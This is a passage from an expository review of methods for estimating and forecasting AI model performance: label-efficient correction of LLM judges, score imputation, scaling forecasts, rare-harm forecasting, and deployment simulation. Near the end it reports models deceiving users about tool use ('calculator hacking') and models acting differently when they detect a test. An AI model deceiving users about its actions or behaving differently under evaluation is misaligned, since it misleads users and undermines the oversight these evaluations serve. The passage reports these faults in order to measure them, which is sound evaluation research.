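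A more recent test also gave good results on average but large errors in some populations. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tried several confidence methods on 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks. Seven of the shifts were real, from skin-lesion pictures collected at other institutions, and the rest were artificial corruptions of small photographs. Some categories were much rarer than others in the training data, and networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common category and underconfident when they predict a rare one, so a single threshold suits neither kind of prediction.

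Thresholded confidence's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with a single threshold and 3.5 with a separate threshold for each category. Adding temperature scaling, also fitted by category, reduced the error to 2.9. But when the researchers kept only the two rarest categories in one test, the methods' average error was 27 points, and the versions fitted by category reduced it only to 22.

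Accuracy was also the easiest measure to estimate. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of a category's cases that the model finds, were off by an average of 20 percentage points with the existing methods and 15 with the new ones. A clinic could not rely on such estimates to know how many melanomas its model misses.

### Agreement between models

Two models agree on a case if they give the same answer, which anyone can check without knowing whether the answer is right. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use this. When neural networks' accuracies on original and shifted data lie on a line, as in Miller and colleagues' experiments, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on a line too, and the two lines almost coincide. An analyst can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels from the new population, and use it to predict accuracy:

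1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the original cases and on the new ones.
2. Transform the rates with Φ<sup>−1</sup>, as for accuracies, and fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b*.
3. Put each network's original accuracy into the same line to predict its accuracy on the new cases.

For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, agreement gave *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. VGG-15 scored 93.0% on the old test, so the line predicts 85.5% on the new one. Its measured score was 84.9%.

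A refined version also uses each network's agreement rates on the new data. Each pair of networks gives an equation for the average of their two transformed accuracies, and three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each network's accuracy. Baek and colleagues compared this version with thresholded confidence. The R² values are for the agreement line, and the errors are averages in percentage points.

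| Shift | R² for agreement | Error, agreement | Error, thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

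The two methods did about equally well on the first four shifts, though thresholded confidence was less accurate for weak models. Both did worse on the last two, where the agreement rates were scattered. The main advantage of the agreement method is that an analyst can see that scatter without labels and treat it as a warning. On the wildlife photographs, average confidence did slightly better than either method, with an error of 4.5 points.

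The method needs several networks, but they can be saved copies of one network from different stages of its training. With such copies, the average error was 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet test. The method does not work for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, because their agreement line had a different slope from their accuracy line. Baek and colleagues don't know why neural networks behave differently, so nobody can say in advance when the two lines will fail to match.

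The lines may not match for large pretrained models. For them to match, models have to agree less on the new data as their accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that models fine-tuned from one large model remain much more alike than networks trained separately, so they may keep agreeing while making the same mistakes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes that neither line appears under every kind of shift. The impossibility result makes some failures unavoidable. For example, two models that detect shadows on X-rays agree just as often whether illness or smoking has become more common, so their agreement can't show which change occurred.

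### Correcting an automatic judge with a few labels

A few labels from the target population can replace an assumption about the shift. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives an example with a detector that flags failures in AI systems when its score passes a threshold. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when the detector finds more of the failures and raises fewer false alarms. With the default threshold, the median F1 across several benchmarks was 0.706. Choosing the threshold on ten randomly selected labelled items raised the median to 0.793. A correction based on a label-free estimate of the share of failures lowered it from 0.706 to 0.690 or 0.571, depending on the starting assumption.

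Ten labels can improve a threshold, but they are too few to measure accuracy. If a model is right 78% of the time, an accuracy estimate from ten cases has a standard error of 13 percentage points. To get more evidence cheaply, developers often use a language model to judge the answers. Such judges make systematic errors. They tend to overrate their own answers and longer ones, and their verdict when comparing two answers can depend on the order of the answers. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them by rule of thumb.

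Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a better correction, based on older methods from survey sampling. The analyst averages the judge's verdicts over many unlabelled cases, then subtracts the judge's average error on a few labelled ones:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{verdict}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{verdict}_j - \text{truth}_j\big)$$

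Suppose the judge approves 84% of a model's answers to 10,000 questions. On another 200 questions, experts check the answers too. The judge disagrees with them on 10%, approving 8% that are wrong and rejecting 2% that are right, so it is six points too generous. The estimate is 84% − 6 = 78%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the correction with the uncertainty in the judge's average:

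$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.06^2}{200} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{10{,}000}} = 0.022$$

Combining the judge's verdicts with the 200 expert labels gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 for the labels alone. Without the judge, the analyst would need about 350 expert labels for the same precision. The judge's verdicts alone have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but the estimate they give is six points too high.

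Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled cases, so having the judge mark a million answers would barely reduce it. More labels would reduce it, and so would a judge whose errors varied less from case to case. For example, a judge that approved the same share of wrong answers but never rejected a right one would make the correction more precise.

The method assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy, but its basic form requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to be random samples from the same population. If the experts label last year's questions, or the ones that are quickest to check, the correction may be wrong for the other 10,000. The judge also must not have learned from the 200 labelled cases, or it will look more accurate than it is. If the judge is bad enough, correcting for its error adds more noise than its verdicts remove. A later version avoids this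 by giving the verdicts less weight when they correlate only weakly with the truth.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any such correction can achieve. They consider right-or-wrong scores and unbiased methods that use random samples of labelled and judged cases. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the labels can be worth at most

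$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, however many cases the judge marks. They then prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right, provided it agrees at least half the time. In that situation, the best possible judge is worth no more than doubling the number of labels.

A judge that makes as many mistakes as the model has trouble telling the model's mistakes from its own. Suppose both are right 90% of the time. The value of 200 labels then depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

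| The judge's ten mistakes per 100 answers | Share approved | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects ten right answers | 80% | 360 labels |
| It rejects five right answers and approves five wrong ones | 90% | 250 labels |
| It approves all ten wrong answers | 100% | 200 labels |

The judge in the last row agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information because it approves everything. The judge in the middle row has no bias, but the analyst can't know that without checking, and checking removes most of the benefit. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save, though developers often report it as evidence that the judge is reliable.

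A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more labels, but it may not. In the case with 10,000 questions, the judge graded 90% of the answers correctly, while the model answered only 78% of the questions correctly. Even with the best weighting and unlimited questions, the 200 labels would have given an estimate only as precise as about 380 labels would give without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the maximum gain for real models. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where one model's answers replaced the answer key, the gain exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' replies, it stayed below two for every model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain somewhat, to slightly above two for one model about five points less accurate than the judge.

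Those models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on how capable the models are. It applies whenever developers want to evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge. The limit matters less when an answer is easier to check than to produce, or when a company uses a strong model to evaluate a cheaper one it plans to deploy.

### When the judge's errors change the ranking

A judge's error cancels in a comparison of two models if it raises both scores by the same amount, but Dorner and colleagues show that the error can instead reverse their order. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and two better models are right wherever the judge is right. Both match the judge on those questions. On the questions that the judge gets wrong, the more accurate model gives more right answers, so it matches the judge less often and receives the lower score.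 The judge therefore ranks all such models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

Real models don't overlap so neatly, but the order of the ten leading models still changed a great deal when Llama 3 70B, which got 79% of MMLU right, supplied the answer key. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time for every model can reliably order only models more than 30 points apart. To order models a few points apart, it would have to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time.

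Judged comparisons still have an advantage over judged scores. When a different model does the judging, preferences between pairs of answers are likely to change less than scores for single answers, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

The correction with a few labels also works for comparisons. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied it to the gap between two translation systems, using six datasets in which people had scored every translation. With one language-model judge and no correction, intervals meant to contain the true gap 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

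The share of human labels saved was roughly the square of the correlation, across texts, between the judge's and the human raters' score gaps for the two systems, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%. With few labels, the standard significance test could give too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test for such cases. Comparing the systems on the same texts also helped. If they had translated different texts, the variance of the corrected estimate would have been 11% to 167% higher on average, depending on the dataset.

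## Forecasting language-model scores from other results

The methods for saving labels all require running the model on the new cases. For a language model working as an agent, one evaluation on long research or engineering tasks can cost tens of thousands of dollars, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues note in *EVALBUILDER* (2026). A developer may also want to know how well a model will do before paying to train it. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast scores from existing results, such as scores on other benchmarks or the results of smaller models.

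Forecasts with small errors can still put models in the wrong order. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated models' scores on whole benchmarks from 20 questions each. On HellaSwag, the estimates were off by 2.0 points on average, and Kendall's τ between the estimated and true rankings was 0.90. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the average error was 2.8 points, but τ was only 0.57. The models' true scores were probably closer together on WinoGrande, so errors of a few points put more pairs of models in the wrong order.

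### Filling in a table of published scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers report different benchmarks, so only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs had scores. The paper's method, BenchPress, estimates the missing ones.

BenchPress works because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. In the parts of the table without gaps, two factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models. The first resembles general ability, and the second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other. But these parts were small (one covered seven models on ten benchmarks), and two factors can easily account for most of the variation among so few models. The predictions of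 hidden scores are better evidence for two factors, because they were most accurate with two and got worse with more.

The method has four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to the log-odds scale, then rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
2. Calculate each model's average on this scale.
3. Give each model two further numbers, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, and each benchmark two numbers, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>. Choose them so that the formula below fits the known scores as closely as possible, with a penalty for large numbers.
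4. Use the formula to fill the empty cells, then convert the results back to percentages.

$$\text{predicted score} = \text{model's average} + u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$$

Suppose a model's average is 0.8, its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and the benchmark's are 0.6 and 0.5. The prediction is 0.8 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.9. If the benchmark's average is at 50% and its standard deviation is one unit of log-odds, a prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 71%.

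To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the predictions missed by more than that. They also checked how often the completed table put two models in the right order on a benchmark:

| True gap between the two models | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Any gap | 83.8% |
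| At least 1 point | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% |

Some of these pairs compare a predicted score with a real one, which makes the order easier to get right. The figures also imply that BenchPress did much worse on pairs less than five points apart, getting roughly 56% of them right. This estimate treats the percentages it is based on, which are medians across benchmarks, as averages. A buyer choosing between two leading models often faces a gap of less than five points.

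The hidden scores came from the same table as the known ones, and the table included models released later than the one being predicted. In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error because they counted the known scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 25 published scores, ten of them known, the median of all 25 errors would be the third-smallest of the 15 real ones.

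BenchPress can also estimate how reliable each of its predictions is. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. Predictions were better when the table had many scores for both the model and the benchmark, and when it included a similar model and a similar benchmark. This makes it hard to predict scores for a new model unlike any earlier one, which may be the scores people most want to know.

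A language model can make such forecasts too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. With the names, it could use what it had learned about those models and benchmarks, perhaps including the scores it was supposed to predict.

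All these forecasts are of published scores, which developers obtain with different prompts, scaffolds and settings. If contamination has inflated those scores, the forecasts will be inflated too.

### Benchmarks written by AI agents

Another way to avoid running an expensive benchmark is to build a cheaper substitute. Zhu and colleagues designed EvalBuilder to test whether an AI agent can do this. The agent has 16 hours to create about 50 new tasks and a program that marks the answers. The new tasks should rank ten models in the same order as the original benchmark, which is either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a set of 89 command-line tasks). The agent sees the original results for seven of the models, and the other three are held out until it has finished.

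Zhu and colleagues warn that a substitute benchmark can preserve the models' order while shifting or compressing all their scores. The flawed test in Raschka's example similarly kept the order but got every score wrong. Five agents each wrote one substitute for each original benchmark, and these substitutes distorted the scores and only partly preserved the order. The table shows five of the ten results. Its last column gives the ratio of the spread of the models' scores on the substitute to their spread on the original, so 1 means no change.

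| Agent | Original benchmark | Pairs in the right order | Average score error | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 69% | 21 points | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 62% | 8 points | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench | 60% | 22 points | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench | 43% | 3 points | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench | 40% | 19 points | 3.91 |

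The benchmark that ordered the models best gave scores that were 21 points too low on average, while the one with the smallest score error ordered them less accurately than chance. This can happen when the models' true scores are close together, because a test that gives every model about the same score can then have a small error without showing which model is better.

A substitute's success on the seven visible models poorly predicted its success on the three held-out ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench correctly ordered 14 of 20 pairs of visible models but only 3 of 22 pairs that included a held-out one. The held-out models were new to the agent, but they were recent and much like the visible ones. With only ten models, the exact percentages are uncertain, but none of these substitutes could safely replace the original benchmark for either purpose.

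### Matching a model's abilities to a question's demands

A benchmark score doesn't show which questions a model will get right. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to predict success on individual questions. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Ratings run from 0, meaning the question makes no demand of that kind, to 5 or more.

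GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, following written guidelines with examples of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. To stop other demands from distorting the estimate, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than the level being tested.

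These profiles can explain why one model does well on some reasoning tests and badly on others. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands only 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. It got 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with several demands of 4 or 5. GPQA, a science test, demands less reasoning than the easier version of OlymMATH, but the model did slightly worse on GPQA because that test also requires knowledge of natural science.

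Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest for each language model to predict the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly. The random forest learns from the model's past answers how demand ratings relate to success. Its inputs are the question's 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

Here the ordering is of questions, not models. The researchers measure it with AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model gets right received a higher predicted probability than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. They measure the level with calibration error, the average distance between the predicted probabilities and how often the model is actually right. The study's preprint, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), compares the method with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question:

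| Test questions | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, fine-tuned model | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.2 points | 7.5 points |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 3.7 points | 12.1 points |

Predictions based on the demand ratings are more reliable on unfamiliar material, and a calibration error of 3.7 points would be low enough for many purposes. But that figure is an average, and a predictor can overestimate scores on one benchmark and underestimate them on another.

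The decline was steeper for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The problem will be worse for today's models, which are much stronger than o1, unless the researchers add harder questions and extend the scales.

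Each predictor was tested on benchmarks left out of its training, but it had learned from thousands of the same model's answers to other questions. A newly released model would have to answer the rated questions before anyone could forecast its results this way.

### Why loss is easier to forecast than accuracy

A developer can forecast how well a model will do before it exists by training smaller models and extrapolating from their results. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If a model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Developers average this loss over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions.

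A common forecast has two steps, which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues describe in *DataDecide* (2025). The developer first fits a curve that relates loss to *C*, the amount of computation used in training, and then a curve that relates accuracy to loss:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

In the first formula, loss falls smoothly towards a floor, *E*. The second is an S-shaped curve on which accuracy rises from *b* to *a* + *b* as loss falls, so *k* is negative. The small models supply the data for fitting the other constants.

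Loss changes smoothly because it rewards partial progress, whereas accuracy counts only whether the best-rated answer is right. Suppose that on a four-choice question, models of every size give the most tempting wrong answer a probability of 40%:

| Model | Probability of the right answer | −ln *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 15% | 1.90 | Wrong |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 | Wrong |
| Third | 35% | 1.05 | Wrong |
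| Largest | 45% | 0.80 | Right |

The probability rises by ten points each time, but accuracy on this question stays at zero for the first three models. If many questions in a benchmark follow this pattern at about the same model size, benchmark accuracy will jump at a point that can't be predicted from the smaller models' accuracy.

The second step can also magnify errors from the first. At its steepest point, the S-curve changes by *a*|*k*|/4 per unit of loss. With *a* = 0.75 and *k* = −8, an error of 0.02 in the forecast loss changes the forecast accuracy there by three percentage points.

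Many tasks don't follow such a curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, and on others it gets worse and then better.

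The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. This helps a developer compare two models whose losses are known. But to forecast accuracy at a lower loss than any model has reached, the developer still has to extend the second curve beyond the data.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curves with a neural network that learned from the training histories of publicly released models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The network also worked on model families and tasks absent from its training data, a harder test than predicting hidden scores from the same families.

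### Choosing a training recipe with small models

Developers often run small experiments to choose between options for a large model, such as which text to train it on. They then need the order of the options, and a forecast with small errors can get that wrong. In this made-up example, the more accurate forecast leads to the worse choice:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
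| Large model's true score | 50% | 49% | A is better |
| Forecast 1, off by 1 point | 49% | 50% | B |
| Forecast 2, off by 8 or 9 points | 42% | 40% | A |

Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small experiments lead to the right choice between two training recipes. They prepared 25 recipes with different text sources and filtering methods. They used each recipe to train models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained each size three times from different random starting points. They counted one recipe as better than another if its largest models had a higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

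A forecast's *decision accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it picks the winner. Choosing the recipe that did better with 150-million-parameter models was right for about 240 of the 300 pairs, or about 80%. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the computation needed for the largest ones, because it has 15% as many parameters and trains on 15% as much text.

Eight versions of the two-step forecast, each using models of several sizes, picked the winner no more often than the simple ranking did for the same amount of computation. One likely reason is that each recipe's curve has its own fitting error, and these errors don't cancel when the developer compares two recipes. The simple ranking avoids this problem because it doesn't forecast the large model's score.

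Small models were much more useful on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with 0.001% of the computation already gave useful guidance. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that did better than a trivial guess were partly trained versions of the largest ones. Scoring the small models by the probability they gave the right answer also helped, because this measure, like loss, reflects partial progress. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, it raised decision accuracy above 80% with 0.01% of the computation.

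Some of the wrong choices probably did little harm. Scores on a task could vary with a standard deviation of up to two points when a billion-parameter model was retrained on the same recipe, so recipes with nearly equal averages had no clear winner.

The researchers trained the large models too, so they could check every choice, including recipes a developer would have rejected. But the recipes and benchmarks were the same at both sizes, and the larger models had less than seven times as many parameters as the 150-million-parameter ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and a recipe that performs best at a billion may not perform best at that size.

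### From thousands of tests to billions of uses

Some decisions depend on whether a model will ever do something, such as give instructions for making a poison, and not on its average performance. If it does so once in a million requests, the chance that 10,000 tests will miss it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 99\%$$

A service that handles a billion requests would give about 1,000 such answers on average. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests without seeing one can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate of one in a million.

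In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating the chance that each request produces a harmful answer. Because a language model's answers vary, even a request it usually refuses may have a small chance of producing one. The researchers estimate this chance either by asking many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. They then forecast the highest chance in a much larger set of requests.

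The forecast relies on a pattern in the riskiest requests. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that one request in *n* exceeds, then

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-\beta}$$

for constants *c* and *β*, which the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. On this curve, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor. In a made-up example where the factor is 0.8:

| Number of requests | Typical chance of harm from the riskiest request |
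|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0.28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90% |

An evaluator who measured the first two rows could forecast the others without ever having seen a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. A forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from typical requests.

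Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that counted a wider range of harmful answers, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

Predicting which model would do better was difficult too. Jones and colleagues forecast which of two language models would write the most effective harmful request on a fixed budget, when one was cheaper and could write many more requests. Their forecasts were right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. The two models' best requests were often about equally effective. When their effectiveness differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

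In all these experiments, the small and large sets of requests came from the same source, so the experiments tested only the effect of having more requests. Real users can also change their requests as they learn what works. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold one. A trial with real users would give developers more realistic requests to extrapolate from, but it couldn't show how requests will change later.

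## Measured performance in real use

A company that runs a chatbot has many realistic requests on record from people who used the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's records to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

### Replaying old conversations

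Their method works like this:

1. Randomly choose users' messages from conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model check the replies for 20 kinds of fault, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool.
4. Use the share of replies with each fault as the forecast. After release, run the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

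The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had changed the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The method can therefore distinguish common faults from rare ones. But multiplying every forecast by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't show that the forecast rates are accurate. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.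 Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will have the same fault rates as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the truth than this forecast on 11 of the 20 faults, but no better overall. It was closer on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers most need warning of the large changes, but they can't know in advance which rates will change.

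The simulation was better at predicting the direction of a large change. In 84% of such cases across the releases, it correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common. On banned content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses to test its models.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own release. The users were the same, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

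Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers used one language model to simulate the tools' responses and another to distinguish real runs from simulated ones. The second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code and past tool responses.

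Models may act differently when they detect a test. A detector built from GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

The forecasts and the outcomes depend on the same automatic checks, so both will omit any fault the checks miss. The study also excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. The rarest faults may never appear in the simulation, so forecasting them would require the kind of extrapolation that Jones and colleagues use.

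Researchers without access to a company's private records can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.4, and in 64% of cases the forecasts were right about which of two models would do better.

### Software patches that pass the tests

A benchmark can use real tasks but a different standard of success from the one that matters in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, a model succeeds if its patch, or change to the code, passes a set of automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

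METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares whether patches pass SWE-bench's automatic tests with whether maintainers would merge them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

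Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of these were only untidy, but others failed to fix the bug or broke code elsewhere.

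The evidence about progress is weaker. Merge rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The models got only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The 24-point gap therefore can't serve as a standard correction for newer models or other ways of using them.

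Automatic tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the original developers often wrote such tests to check their own change, without trying to allow for every valid solution.

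METR found this problem much less often than OpenAI did. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, which probably increased the share with faulty tests.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. It concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training, and stopped reporting scores on it.

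### Grading code by whether a maintainer would merge it

FrontierCode is meant to predict whether maintainers would accept a patch, without asking them to review every one. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. Others concern qualities such as readability. Software checks what it can, and a language model judges the rest.

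One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed the correct output, but the patch failed because a later change to the function could affect only the first line.

In FrontierCode, a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. A model's score is therefore not its merge rate. If 60% of a model's patches pass every blocker and those patches meet 80% of the weighted criteria on average, the model scores 48%.

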